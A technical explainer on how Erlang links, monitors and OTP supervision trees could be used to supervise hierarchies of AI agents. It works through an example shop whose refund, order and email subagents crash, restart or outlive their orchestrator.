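# Erlang supervision trees and linked processes as a pattern for AI agent hierarchies

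## Erlang processes, supervisors and hierarchies of AI agents

Engineers at the Swedish telecommunications company Ericsson created the programming language Erlang in the 1980s for telephone exchanges. An Erlang program consists of many small processes that run at the same time. Some of them, called supervisors, only start, stop and restart other processes. A supervisor can have other supervisors beneath it, so the program forms a tree with the working processes at the bottom. Engineers now propose the same structure for AI agents, which have also begun to work in hierarchies, with one agent creating and directing others. Agents also fail often enough that developers have to plan for it.

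### Processes that share nothing

An Erlang process is a lightweight running program with its own memory, which no other process can read or change. Processes influence each other only by sending signals. The most common signal is an ordinary message, which carries a copy of the data, never a pointer to it. In his doctoral thesis on the language, *Making reliable distributed systems in the presence of software errors*, Joe Armstrong (2003) wanted two processes on one computer to be as independent as if they ran on separate computers. The sender therefore must not wait for the receiver, because a fault in the receiver could then block the sender forever. Delivery is not guaranteed, so if the sender needs to know that a message arrived, the receiver has to send a confirmation.

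Most languages offer threads, which share memory, so a bug in one thread can corrupt data that another depends on. Erlang processes can't corrupt each other's data this way, but Armstrong concedes that they all use the same processor and physical memory, so one that uses too much of either can leave too little for the others.

Erlang provides its own processes without relying on the operating system, and creates them orders of magnitude faster than most operating systems create theirs, so programmers can use many of them. Armstrong allows ten processes per session in his calculation for a switch with ten thousand simultaneous user sessions, which makes a hundred thousand processes in all.

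An Erlang process is a kind of actor. Computer scientists use this term for an isolated unit that communicates by passing messages, in any programming language. The name goes back to a 1973 paper by Carl Hewitt, Peter Bishop and Richard Steiger. *Supervision Without Blocking* (2026) recounts how Gul Agha later developed the idea into a formal account of isolated state and asynchronous messages.

### Telephone exchanges with bugs in them

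Ericsson set up its Computer Science Laboratory in 1981, partly to find new structures for its future telephone switches. Tens of thousands of people may use one switch at the same time. The software runs to several million lines, and engineers have to repair and extend it while calls are going through. Armstrong cites a figure that a switch typically has less than two hours of downtime in forty years.

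Nobody knows how to write several million lines of code without mistakes, so the Ericsson group assumed their software would contain some. Engineers had long handled broken hardware by installing a spare. A spare copy of a faulty program does not help, as Armstrong remarked on the Erlang mailing list when he advertised the thesis, because both copies fail for the same reason.

Armstrong started work in 1986 by adding concurrent processes to Prolog, a logic programming language. By the end of 1987 the result was called Erlang and had its first serious trial, a prototype of features for a private office telephone exchange. The engineers on that trial reported in 1989 that Erlang had cut their design effort by a factor of between 9 and 22, compared with the language then used for the product. The prototype covered about a tenth of the exchange's functions, and people at Ericsson argued hotly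 over the reported reduction.

Erlang faced a bigger test in 1995, when an eight-year Ericsson project to build a next-generation switch collapsed and the company restarted it in Erlang. The Erlang libraries took the name OTP, the Open Telecom Platform, that year. OTP supplies generic processes called behaviours, including the supervisor, and programmers write only the functions specific to their application. Ericsson delivered the new switch, the AXD301, in 1998, and by 2003 it contained more than 1.7 million lines of Erlang. Also in 1998, Ericsson banned the language for new products, mainly because it wanted to use software technologies rather than produce them, and then released it as open source that December. Development has continued since, and Nord (2026), in *Erlang/OTP 29.0*, announced the latest major version in May 2026.

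Erlang programmers summarize their approach to bugs as "let it crash". A process that meets a condition its programmer did not foresee should terminate immediately rather than try to repair itself. Another process, its supervisor, then handles recovery, in the simplest case by starting a replacement from a known initial state.

When a process dies, a signal goes to every process connected to it by a two-way link, and the supervisor's restart strategy determines which of its children to restart. Armstrong strictly separates work from recovery, so workers don't have to handle recovery and supervisors do nothing else. He also noticed that recovery code is often generic, so one supervisor program can serve many quite different applications.

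### AI agents and what ends them

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as a system that observes an environment and acts on it, often towards a set goal. Most current agents are built around a large language model, which by itself only turns text into more text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, does everything else. It builds the context (the text the model receives at each step), runs the tools and stores the state. When the model's output contains a tool call, which names a tool and gives its input, the harness carries out the call and adds the result to the context for the next step. *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic's account of its hosted agent service, reduces every tool to a call that takes a name and an input and returns a string.

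A tool call that only reads data, such as looking up an order, can be repeated without harm. Other calls produce an external side effect, which is a change outside the agent's own memory that a restart does not undo, such as a payment or a sent email.

An orchestrator is an agent that hands out work, and a subagent is an agent that the orchestrator creates to do part of it. Each subagent has its own context window, tools and instructions (Anthropic, *Building agents*, 2026). *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a run in which one lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Anthropic nonetheless advises companies to merge many of their subagents back into a single agent, and to keep subagents for parallel work, checking results, and jobs whose parts need different permissions.

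Agents stop for several reasons, some of which don't arise in a telephone switch. In the simplest case, the process running the harness crashes, for example because of a bug in the prompt-formatting code. The provider (the company whose servers run the model) may also return an error, or a request may time out. Elixir Lens' *The BEAM Was Ready for AI Agents. Were We?*, a newsletter piece about running agents on Erlang's virtual machine, treats such failures as inevitable in production.

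A model can take in only a limited amount of text, called its context window. When a response fills that window, the model stops, even if the answer is unfinished. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* advises developers to treat such a response as truncated. But both truncated responses and refusals arrive as successful replies with a code attached, so a harness that checks only for errors would mistake a truncated answer for a complete one, and no supervisor would be notified.

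A person can also stop an agent deliberately. Anthropic lets a user halt every thread of a multi-agent session with one interrupt, or halt a single thread by naming it. Strands Agents, another agent framework, has separate codes for a run that somebody cancelled and a run that has paused for human input. A supervisor needs to recognize when a person has stopped an agent, because restarting it automatically would overrule that person.

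### The proposed correspondence

In the proposal, agents take the place of processes. Each agent has a private context, as a process has private memory, and agents exchange prompts and results as processes exchange messages. The orchestrator or the harness acts as the supervisor. A human at the top of the tree receives the failures that nothing lower down could resolve.

Agents may suit this arrangement. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one treats another as a tool call with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they have to deal with each other as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. Like Erlang processes, agents that share a machine can also disrupt each other by using up its resources. Before the researchers gave each agent its own virtual machine, they ran about 100 agents on one shared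 machine and had to stop or restart more than half of those runs because memory, disk or processor time ran out.

*Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (Zhu, 2026) describes a tree that runs from a temporary worker up to the specialist lead that created it, then to a review domain, and finally to a human. An agent holds permissions only for the length of its task, and loses them if it times out, misses a heartbeat (the regular signal that it is still running), exhausts its budget or is ordered to halt. Zhu supports the design with a prototype and small-sample tests, and makes no broad claim about its performance. *Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a running system for homes, laboratories and factory floors, in which a language model writes each agent as Python code and an Erlang-style supervisor restarts any agent that crashes.

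The correspondence between supervision trees and agent hierarchies first fails at the supervisor. In OTP, this is a small fixed program that follows instructions for starting, stopping and restarting each child, so very little in it can go wrong. *Supervision Without Blocking* describes it as a synchronous, single-threaded process. An orchestrator, by contrast, may itself be a model. Stevens Institute of Technology describes it as a project manager that interprets a request, splits it into subtasks, delegates them and combines the results. Like a supervisor, it leaves the work itself to others, but interpreting a request takes judgement, which an Erlang supervisor does not have. The orchestrator can also fill its own context, refuse, or respond inconsistently to the same situation. Reid and colleagues warn that its limitations can become bottlenecks for the whole system, because the agents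 below it generally do not see the full task and so cannot notice that it has split the task badly.

The word "supervisor" can mean different things in Erlang and in AI agent systems. The "supervisor" in *Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents* (2025) would be a worker in Erlang, because it consists of calls to a language model, which writes instructions for a second model and reviews the code it returns.

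A post on the engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) argues that the component that failed cannot be the one that decides how to recover. Taken literally, this lets an orchestrator decide how to recover from a subagent's failure unless the orchestrator failed too, which is often the case. If the subagent went wrong because the orchestrator gave it a muddled instruction, the same confusion is still in the orchestrator's context when it chooses the remedy.

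One solution is to make the harness the supervisor. Kasnesis and colleagues do this, using ordinary code to restart agents. Zhu splits the job between a reviewing agent, which authorises the recovery, and a fixed workflow program, which carries it out. Anthropic's hosted service uses both arrangements. When a harness crashes, a new one reads the session log, which records everything that has happened so far, and continues from the last event. When the container running the agent's code dies, the harness reports the failure to the model as a tool-call error, and the model decides whether to retry.

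A supervisor written as fixed code can detect that an agent has stopped, but it cannot judge whether a refund the agent just approved made sense.

### A shop with three subagents

Suppose a shop runs an orchestrator with three subagents, which start in this order. The first reads orders from the shop's records, the second issues refunds through a payment service, and the third emails customers. This is an ordinary set-up. KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), an article in the German trade press, says that many company systems look like the firm's organisation chart, with an orchestrator above one subagent for invoices, one for shipping and one for returns.

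A customer returns a kettle that cost 40 euros. One subagent finds the order, a second sends the payment service a request to refund 40 euros, and a third writes to the customer. If the first subagent crashes, a supervisor can start another and the shop loses a few seconds. But if the second crashes after the payment service has paid and before the shop's records show the payment, its replacement starts with no memory of the first attempt and finds the order still marked as awaiting a refund. It sends the request again, and the customer receives 80 euros.

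A dropped phone call leaves little behind, and the caller can dial again, but an agent's payments and emails remain after the agent crashes. The shop may be able to recover the second payment of 40 euros, but it cannot unsend an email. The guide to airsstack, an actor framework, lists financial transactions among the poor candidates for "let it crash" because they must either complete or roll back. The question is whether supervised restart suits agents that make payments and send emails, and what engineers must add to make it safe.

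## Links, exit signals and monitors

Another process has to detect that the shop's refund agent has died before anything can restart it. Erlang provides links and monitors for this. A link ties two processes together, so that a crash in one also ends the other unless the other is set up to handle it. A monitor lets one process watch another without ending when the other crashes.

Erlang's approach to failure comes from AXE, an older Ericsson telephone exchange. *A History of Erlang* (Armstrong, 2007) describes the principle that when a process or a piece of hardware fails, only the transaction it was handling should be affected. Separate memory protects the other calls, but several processes may be working on the same call, and if one dies, the rest may have nothing useful to do. Links let a programmer specify which processes should end together. *Notes on A History of Erlang* (2008) quotes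 Armstrong's statement that links exist to control how errors spread between processes.

In the same passage, Armstrong explains why Erlang has one process handle another's failure. A fault-tolerant system needs at least two computers, because a crashed computer can't repair itself. Each computer observes the other and takes over its work if it crashes. Erlang applies this arrangement to processes, and a link can join two processes on different machines.

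### Creating a link

A process creates a link by calling `link` with another process's identifier. According to Erlang/OTP's *Processes*, a chapter of the current manual, two processes can have only one link between them, so repeating the call changes nothing. Either process can remove the link with `unlink`. Erlang links always work in both directions, though Ergo's *Links And Monitors* describes a framework that also has one-way links.

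Course material from Uppsala University uses two processes to show the effect of linking. A parent sleeps for five seconds, while its worker exits after three seconds with the reason `some_error`. If the parent created the worker with `spawn`, the parent finishes without an error. If it used `spawn_link`, it also dies after three seconds, with the same reason.

`spawn_link` creates the process and the link in a single step. If a program calls `spawn` and then `link` instead, the parent can die between the two calls, and the child keeps running unlinked.

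If the child dies before the parent calls `link`, there is no process to link to. Niskanen (2005), in *catch link(Pid) when trapping exits*, worked out on the Erlang mailing list what happens next. If the child was on the same machine and the parent does not trap exits, the call fails with the error `noproc`, meaning "no process". Otherwise the call succeeds, and the parent then receives an exit signal with the reason `noproc`. openSUSE's *Document noconnection error more prominently*, a patch to the official documentation, explains that the cases differ because Erlang raises the error immediately only where checking takes little work.

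In both cases the parent loses the child's real exit reason. Suppose the shop's orchestrator creates its order reader with `spawn`, and the order reader finds the kettle order in a cache and finishes successfully before the orchestrator calls `link`. The orchestrator then gets the error `noproc` and crashes unless its code catches the error. With `spawn_link`, it would have carried on.

### What a dying process sends

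Every process terminates with an exit reason, which can be any Erlang value. A process that runs out of code ends with the reason `normal`. After a run-time error, the reason consists of the error and a stack trace, which lists the function calls that led to the error. A process can also end itself by calling `exit` with a reason the programmer chooses.

*A Formalisation of Core Erlang, a Concurrent Actor Language* (Bereczky, Horpácsi and Thompson, 2023) defines these events mathematically for a core subset of the language, with computer-checked proofs. A live process has five parts: the expression it is evaluating, the rest of its computation, its message queue, its set of links, and the setting for whether it traps exits. When the process dies, only a list remains, which pairs each linked process with the exit reason to send it. The dead process sends these exit signals one at a time, removing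 each entry from the list, and disappears once the list is empty.

Each exit signal carries the sender's identifier, the receiver's identifier, the exit reason and a flag showing whether it came over a link. Any process can also deliberately send an exit signal to another process, linked or not, and this signal has the flag off.

The function for deliberately sending an exit signal is now called `exit_signal`. Before OTP 29 it was a two-argument version of `exit`, which was easy to confuse with the one-argument `exit` that ends the process calling it. Erlang/OTP's release notes, *OTP 29.0* (2026), give clearer naming as the main reason for the change. The old function still works, but the developers plan a compiler warning against it in OTP 30, so older Erlang code will look different from new code.

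The Erlang manual sets no upper limit on how long a signal takes to arrive. Erlang guarantees only that signals from one process to another arrive in the order they were sent. If the refund agent crashes after sending the orchestrator a message that the payment went through, the message arrives before the exit signal. The guarantee does not cover the order of signals from different senders, and signals can be lost if the connection between machines breaks.

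### What the receiver does

An exit signal can arrive at any point in the receiver's code, even if the receiver is not waiting for messages, and the receiver cannot block or delay it. Depending on the exit reason and on whether the receiver traps exits, the receiver ignores the signal, terminates, or gets the signal as an ordinary message in its queue. The message contains the word `EXIT`, the sender's identifier and the exit reason.

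| Exit reason | Receiver does not trap exits | Receiver traps exits |
|---|---|---|
| `normal`: the sender finished | Continues as if nothing had happened | Gets a message |
| Any ordinary error, such as `some_error` | Dies with the same reason | Gets a message |
| `kill`, from a direct call to `exit_signal` | Dies with the reason `killed` | Dies with the reason `killed` |
| `kill`, over a link | Dies with the reason `kill` | Gets a message |
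| `killed`, over a link: someone killed the sender | Dies with the reason `killed` | Gets a message |
| `noproc`: there was no process to link to | On the same machine, the call to `link` fails instead; otherwise dies with the reason `noproc` | Gets a message |
| `noconnection`: the connection to the other machine failed | Dies with the reason `noconnection` | Gets a message |

If either process removed the link before the signal arrived, the receiver ignores the signal whatever its reason.

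The table follows the current manual. Bereczky and his co-authors found an earlier version of these rules ambiguous and had to test Erlang to find out how it behaves.

Virding (2017), in *Exit signals are funny things*, tested how a process treats the exit reason `normal` in an interactive session. He created a linked process that slept forever and sent it an exit signal with the reason `normal`, which it ignored. He then sent the reason `die`, and the process died and ended his session's process through the link. Both results agree with the table. But when the session's process sent `normal` to itself, it died. The pre-OTP 29 edition of Erlang/OTP's *Processes* lists this as an exception to the general rule. With the new `exit_signal` function, a process that sends itself `normal` stays alive.

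### `kill` and `killed`

A programmer can end a process that traps exits by directly sending it an exit signal with the reason `kill`. The process dies immediately and cannot run any cleanup code. It then sends exit signals over its links with the reason `killed` instead of `kill`.

Under the rules that Bereczky and colleagues give, a `kill` that arrives over a link cannot end a process that traps exits. Changing `kill` to `killed` is therefore not needed to protect such processes, although they explain the change that way. They show this with two linked processes, the second of which traps exits. If the first process sends itself `kill` as a signal, it dies with the reason `killed`, and the second gets a message with that reason. If the first process calls `exit(kill)` instead, the reason stays `kill`, but the second still only gets a message. The change does help with diagnosis, since `killed`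 usually means that somebody deliberately ended the process from outside.

Killing the orchestrator to stop a whole group of agents ends every linked subagent that does not trap exits. A linked subagent that does trap them receives a message with the reason `killed` and keeps running unless its code responds by stopping.

### A chain of three processes

Suppose the refund agent creates a helper process to handle the connection to the payment service. The refund agent is linked to both the orchestrator and the helper, but the orchestrator and the helper are not linked to each other. Then the payment service stops responding, and the helper dies with the reason `timeout`.

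If none of these processes trap exits, the helper's exit signal ends the refund agent, which dies with the same reason, `timeout`. The refund agent's exit signal then ends the orchestrator. The orchestrator is also linked to the order reader and the email agent, so the lost connection ends them too, even though neither had anything to do with payments.

If only the orchestrator traps exits, the helper and the refund agent die, but the orchestrator gets a message and the other two subagents keep working. The message contains the refund agent's identifier and the reason `timeout`. It does not identify the helper, because each process puts its own identifier on the exit signals it sends. A developer would need a log or a more detailed exit reason to find out where the failure started.

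If only the refund agent traps exits, the helper's failure doesn't terminate any other process. The refund agent gets a message and can create a new helper, and the orchestrator receives no exit signal because the refund agent is still alive. The refund agent and orchestrator also stay alive if the helper finishes its work and ends with `normal`, even when no process traps exits.

Whether a process traps exits determines how far a crash spreads. The programmer has to decide for each process whether it can respond sensibly when a linked process terminates.

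### When the orchestrator stops before its subagents

Suppose the orchestrator creates the shop's three subagents with `spawn_link`, and none of them trap exits. The refund agent is about to request the 40-euro refund for the kettle when a bug crashes the orchestrator.

The crash produces an exit reason other than `normal`, so all three subagents die when the exit signals reach them. The programmer linked the processes so that subagents would stop spending money once their orchestrator was gone, and a new orchestrator could create new ones. If the signal reaches the refund agent before it has sent its request, no payment takes place. If the signal arrives just afterwards, the agent still dies, but its request is already on its way to the payment service.

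In the second version of the example, the orchestrator hands the refund to a subagent, writes a closing summary and finishes without crashing, so its process ends with the reason `normal`. All three subagents ignore the exit signals and keep running, even though the links worked as the manual describes.

The refund agent may then issue the refund, which would be harmless if the orchestrator had intended it. But it may also wait forever for the orchestrator to answer a question, or keep retrying a failing payment with nobody left to tell it to stop. The email agent might be waiting for a refund confirmation that will never come. All these agents still have their permissions and occupy memory, and some may be running up charges for model calls.

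An orchestrator can exit with reason `normal` before it has finished its work. For example, a harness that treats a truncated answer as complete could return from its last function as usual, and the exit reason would be `normal`. A developer who relied only on links would handle crashes but miss this case.

To stop its subagents when it finishes, an orchestrator can first send each one an exit signal with a reason other than `normal`. It can also exit with such a reason itself, but any linked process above it would then receive the same reason and might die too. Supervisors have a shutdown procedure that ends their children in order.

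Alternatively, the subagent can respond to the normal exit itself. If it traps exits, it gets a message when the orchestrator ends for any reason, and its code can treat that message as an instruction to stop. OTP's generic server, a behaviour for processes that answer requests, already does this. According to *exception exit*, a thread on the Erlang mailing list, OTP calls a server's `terminate` function if the server traps exits and the exit signal comes from the process that started it. A refund agent built this way could record its unfinished payment in `terminate` before it ended.

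### Monitors

A monitor works in one direction. If the orchestrator monitors the refund agent, it is notified when the refund agent dies, but the monitor doesn't cause either process to die when the other does.

A process starts a monitor by calling `erlang:monitor` with the other process's identifier, and the call returns a unique reference. When the other process terminates, the monitoring process receives a `DOWN` message with the reference, the dead process's identifier and its exit reason. The monitoring process does not need to trap exits, and it receives the message for every exit reason, including `normal`. So each subagent in the second version of the refund example could have monitored the orchestrator and stopped when the orchestrator finished.

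If the process to monitor no longer exists, the watcher immediately gets a `DOWN` message with the reason `noproc`. This doesn't crash the watcher, as calling `link` might, but the message doesn't include the real exit reason. `spawn_monitor` avoids this problem by creating the process and the monitor together.

A process can monitor the same target several times. Each monitor produces its own `DOWN` message, and the watcher can cancel one with `erlang:demonitor` without affecting the others, so several parts of a program can watch the same process independently. Suppose the orchestrator uses a library that monitors the refund agent during one request. When the library cancels its monitor, the orchestrator's longer-lasting monitor remains. Two processes can have only one link between them, so if both the orchestrator and the library had relied on a link, the library's call to `unlink` would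 have removed it for both.

Monitors also help with requests that need an answer. The orchestrator can ask the refund agent to refund 40 euros and wait for either a reply or a `DOWN` message, so it will not wait forever for a dead process. It also needs a time limit in case the process is alive but slow. Along with the monitor, Erlang can create a temporary address for the reply, called an alias. If the orchestrator stops waiting and deactivates the alias, Erlang discards any reply that arrives later.

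This keeps late replies out of the orchestrator's queue, but a discarded reply may have been the payment service's confirmation that it had paid a refund. A 30-second timeout means only that no reply arrived in that time, so the orchestrator should not treat the refund as unpaid.

### Choosing between a link and a monitor

A link suits processes that are useless or dangerous without each other. For example, a payment helper that outlives its refund agent would hold open an unused connection. A monitor suits a process that can still do useful work after the other process crashes. The orchestrator should survive the refund agent's crash because it can tell the customer that the refund is late or ask a person for help. Ergo recommends monitors when a process needs to know that another has ended but doesn't depend on it, and gives supervision as the typical case.

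Often a crash should spread in only one direction. If the shop's orchestrator crashes, the email agent should stop too, but the orchestrator should survive a crash of the email agent. An Erlang programmer can arrange this by linking the two and having only the orchestrator trap exits. Erlang's own supervisors use links this way.

The drawback of trapping exits is that it applies to every exit signal a process receives, not only to those from its children. Suppose the shop's owner sees the orchestrator approving the wrong refunds, and a control program sends it an exit signal with the reason `stop`. The signal would normally terminate the orchestrator on arrival, but because the orchestrator traps exits, it gets a message that it has to read and act on. If its code is waiting two minutes for a model's answer and accepts no other message in the meantime, it won't react until the wait ends.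 The control program could send `kill` instead, but then the orchestrator couldn't save its state, and any subagent that traps exits might continue.

The same trade-off applies to the refund agent. If it does not trap exits, an exit signal can stop it between making the payment and entering it in the shop's records. If it does trap them, it can finish the entry before stopping, but a bug can also make it ignore the signal. One compromise is to send an exit signal with an ordinary reason, allow the agent a short time to finish, and then send one with the reason `kill` if it is still running.

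Neither a link nor a monitor passes on a dead process's state. In Armstrong's account, Erlang's designers wanted every process to hold enough information to continue when another part of the system failed, because they had seen that recovery can be impossible if some of the necessary data is on a crashed machine. For example, if a refund agent dies and the only record of its payment request was in its context, the orchestrator may receive a `DOWN` message with the reason `timeout` but cannot determine whether the customer has been paid.

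### Priority messages

A process normally reads messages in the order they arrived, although its code can pick out particular ones. If the orchestrator's queue holds 5,000 progress reports, a new `EXIT` or `DOWN` message goes to the end, and the orchestrator may take a long time to reach it.

Since OTP 28 (2025), a process can have exit and monitor messages placed ahead of ordinary ones in its queue by passing the option `priority` to `link` or `erlang:monitor`. For a link, the option applies only to the process that passed it, and only if that process traps exits. Priority messages stay in order of arrival among themselves. The option does not make the signal itself travel faster. The manual warns that programs should very seldom need priority messages, and that Erlang does not handle large numbers of them efficiently.

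The option introduces a new risk for the refund agent. Suppose the agent tells the orchestrator that the payment went through, then crashes. The signals arrive in that order, but a priority monitor puts the `DOWN` message at the front of the queue, ahead of the payment message. An orchestrator that reacts at once would start a new refund agent while the confirmation of the first refund sat unread in its queue. It should first search the queue for any results from the crashed agent. This is fairly easy in Erlang, because the code that reads messages can select those that match a given pattern.

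### What the signals leave open

Erlang releases a dead process's visible resources before it sends exit signals and `DOWN` messages. These resources include the registered name other processes can use to find it and any in-memory tables it owned. So when the orchestrator learns that the refund agent has died, the name `refunds` is already free for a replacement to register.

The guarantee does not cover native code, which is code written in a language such as C that Erlang programs can call. When an exit signal reaches a process during a long native call, Erlang marks the process as terminating and releases its visible resources, but it cannot force the native code to stop. Linked processes can therefore receive the exit signal while the native code is still running. If the refund agent uses a native library to contact the payment service, the orchestrator might start a replacement before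 the old library call has finished. Erlang restricts what the leftover code can do, such as by preventing it from sending messages to other processes. Native code should also check regularly whether its process is still alive, and stop if it isn't.

Many agents run as separate operating-system programs rather than as Erlang processes. Erlang represents such a program as a port, which a process can link to or monitor, but the exit reason may be misleading. In *Linking a port / exit normal in case of kill -X &lt;os_pid&gt;*, a forum user started an outside program from Elixir, which also runs on Erlang's virtual machine, and then killed it through the operating system. Both the link and the monitor reported the reason as `normal`. The exit code 137, which usually means that a program was forcibly killed, appeared only in a separate status message that the user had requested when starting the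 program. A process that relied on the link and did not trap exits would not have detected the kill. A harness that runs agents this way should request the status message and check the code.

Erlang sends the reason `noconnection` when the connection between two machines fails, even though the process at the other end may still be running. Suppose the orchestrator and the refund agent are on different machines and the network between them fails for a minute. The orchestrator traps exits, so it gets a message with the reason `noconnection`. Meanwhile, the refund agent can still reach the payment service and continues with the refund. If the orchestrator assumes the agent has died and creates a replacement, the shop has two agents processing the refund for the same kettle.

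## How a supervisor starts, stops and restarts its children

So far the shop's orchestrator has had to do its own work and also create, watch and replace its subagents. In OTP, a supervisor does these last three jobs. It links to each of its children and traps exits so that it survives their crashes.

Suppose the shop puts its three subagents under one supervisor. The orchestrator, elsewhere in the program, still assigns their work but no longer starts or replaces them. The supervisor has no information about orders or refunds. It works from a list of child specifications, one per child, and starts the children in that order: the order reader, the refund agent, then the email agent.

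### The child specification

The refund agent's specification could look like this:

```erlang
#{id       => refund_agent,
  start    => {refund_agent, start_link, [kettle_order]},
  restart  => transient,
  shutdown => 40000,
  type     => worker}
```

The `id` is the supervisor's label for the child. The `start` field specifies a function and its arguments. Erlang/OTP's current reference page, *supervisor behaviour*, requires this function to create the child, link it to the supervisor and return the child's process identifier. The `type` is either `worker` or `supervisor`.

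The supervisor starts one child at a time and waits for each start function to return, so the order reader is already running when the refund agent starts. If a start function fails while the supervisor is starting up, the supervisor stops the children it has already started and then terminates. This prevents a failed start from leaving the shop running with only some of its agents. A start function can also return `ignore`, in which case the supervisor continues without that child. The email agent's start function might do this if the shop has switched off customer emails.

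The supervisor can't do anything else while it waits for a child to start. Erlang/OTP's *Supervisor Behaviour*, a chapter of the design guide, therefore makes children responsible for keeping their start-up short. If the refund agent's start function asked a model for a plan and the answer took 40 seconds, a crashed order reader would stay down for that time. The refund agent should finish starting before it calls the model.

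### Restart types

The `restart` field determines whether the supervisor replaces a child that has ended. The supervisor replaces a `permanent` child whatever the exit reason. This is the default, and it suits a process that should always be available, such as the order reader. It is a poor default for an agent that finishes after one job. A permanent refund agent that refunded the kettle and ended with the reason `normal` would start again with the same arguments, and might refund it again.

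The supervisor restarts a `transient` child only if it exits abnormally, with a reason other than `normal`, `shutdown` or `{shutdown, Term}`. This suits the refund agent better, but it depends on an accurate exit reason. If the harness treats a truncated answer as complete, the agent exits with `normal` and the supervisor doesn't restart it, so the refund stays unfinished.

A supervisor never restarts a `temporary` child. A developer might choose this type for an agent whose failures need a decision from the orchestrator or a person. The orchestrator then has to monitor the agent, because the supervisor will not act on the crash. The supervisor also leaves the other children running, because it applies its restart strategy only when the failed child is one it would restart.

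A supervisor may restart an agent that a person meant to stop. If the shop's owner ends the refund agent by sending it `kill`, the agent exits with reason `killed`. The supervisor treats this as a crash and starts a new refund agent if the old one was permanent or transient. The owner should instead call `supervisor:terminate_child`, which ends the agent without replacing it.

Even then, the supervisor keeps the specification and can start the agent again later, for example when another child's crash makes it restart the whole group. Calling `supervisor:delete_child` afterwards removes the specification, but if the supervisor itself restarts, it reads the original list and starts the refund agent again. To prevent further refunds, the owner has to change that list or remove the agent's access to the payment service.

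### Restart strategies

The restart strategy determines which children the supervisor restarts along with the failed one. The order reader is permanent and the other two agents are transient. Suppose the refund agent crashes because its code can't read a reply from the payment service.

| Strategy | Supervisor stops | Supervisor then starts |
|---|---|---|
| `one_for_one` | No other agent | Refund agent |
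| `one_for_all` | Email agent, then order reader | Order reader, refund agent, email agent |
| `rest_for_one` | Email agent | Refund agent, then email agent |

`one_for_one` is the default restart strategy. *Supervision Principles*, a chapter of a 1990s Erlang/OTP manual, describes it as the usual choice for independent processes, and `one_for_all` as the usual choice for processes that depend on each other.

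The shop's agents depend on each other in one direction. The refund agent needs the order reader, and the email agent waits for the refund agent to confirm the payment. Under `one_for_one`, if the refund agent crashed, the email agent would keep waiting for a confirmation from the old process. The new refund agent may send its own confirmation, but the email agent will never act on it if it accepts confirmations only from the old process identifier.

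`one_for_all` avoids this by restarting every agent, but that also stops the order reader, which may have been looking up orders for ten other customers. `rest_for_one` restarts the failed child and every child that started after it. It fits the shop well because each agent starts after the ones it depends on. The restarted email agent still loses any email it was writing to somebody else.

A programmer can also combine strategies by nesting supervisors. The shop could put the refund agent and the email agent under a `one_for_all` supervisor, and that supervisor and the order reader under a `one_for_one` supervisor. A crash in the refund agent would then restart the email agent too, but not the order reader. If the order reader crashed, only that agent would restart, whereas `rest_for_one` would restart all three.

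A child's restart type still applies when the supervisor stops it because another child crashed. If the email agent were temporary, a `rest_for_one` supervisor would stop it when the refund agent crashed, then restart the refund agent without it, so the shop would no longer send emails.

### Many children of the same kind

The fourth strategy, `simple_one_for_one`, is for children that all run the same code. The supervisor has a single child specification and starts with no children. The program adds each child by calling `supervisor:start_child` with extra arguments, which the supervisor appends to those in the specification. With 40 returns open, the shop could have 40 refund agents, each with its own order number, and a crash in one would not affect the other 39. Elixir provides a separate module, `DynamicSupervisor`, for children that a program adds as it runs.

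This comes closest to how an orchestrator creates subagents, because the number of subagents depends on the work. But under every strategy, when a supervisor itself restarts, it does not bring back children that the program added after the supervisor first started. After such a restart, the shop would have 40 open returns and no refund agents. It would need a list of open returns outside the supervisor and code to start an agent for each.

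### What a restarted child gets and loses

The supervisor restarts a child by calling its start function again with the same arguments. The new process inherits nothing else from the old one. Elixir's *Supervisor behaviour* demonstrates this with a counter process that starts at 0. A caller raises the count to 3, then crashes the process by asking it to add the word "oops". The supervisor starts a new process, and the count is back at 0.

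An agent's lost memory includes its context, which holds every instruction, tool result and intermediate conclusion since it started. Its unread messages are lost too. If the orchestrator had just sent the refund agent a correction that the customer kept the kettle's lid and should get only 35 euros, the replacement would never receive it.

The replacement also has a new process identifier. Messages sent to the old identifier are discarded, so other processes usually reach a restarted child through a registered name, which the new process takes over when it starts.

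The replacement's first action depends on how the old agent got its task. If the order was among the start arguments, as in the specification above, the new refund agent begins the same refund from the beginning. If the orchestrator sent the order in a message after the agent started, the new agent sits idle. The orchestrator has to notice the crash, for example through a monitor, and decide whether to resend the order. For payments the second arrangement may be safer, because before the work resumes somebody can check what happened. But the orchestrator then has to do part of the job that the supervisor was meant to take over.

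### How a supervisor stops a child

A supervisor stops children when it applies `one_for_all` or `rest_for_one`, when a process calls `terminate_child`, and when the supervisor itself shuts down. The `shutdown` field sets how it stops each child.

If a child has a time limit for shutting down, the supervisor first sends it an exit signal with the reason `shutdown`. A child that traps exits has until the limit to finish its work and exit with the same reason. If it is still running when the time is up, the supervisor sends `kill`. The default limit for a worker is 5 seconds.

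With the value `brutal_kill`, the supervisor sends `kill` immediately, which is fine for a child with nothing to clean up. With `infinity`, it never sends `kill` and waits until the child exits.

A supervisor stops several children in reverse start order, waiting for each to end before stopping the next. In the shop, the email agent stops first and the order reader last, so the refund agent can still look up an order while it is finishing. The exception is a `simple_one_for_one` supervisor, which may have thousands of children and so stops them all at the same time, in no particular order.

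A generic server that traps exits can do its cleanup in `terminate`, as Tamas explained in *gen_server:terminate/2 question*, a thread on the Erlang mailing list, to a programmer puzzled by the manual's conditions for this call. Those conditions also rule out `brutal_kill`.

The refund agent could use its remaining time to wait for the payment service's reply, write the result in the shop's records and close the connection. It should not start another refund. If the agent allows the payment service 30 seconds to reply, the default limit of 5 seconds could end the agent before the confirmation arrives, so the example specification gives it 40 seconds.

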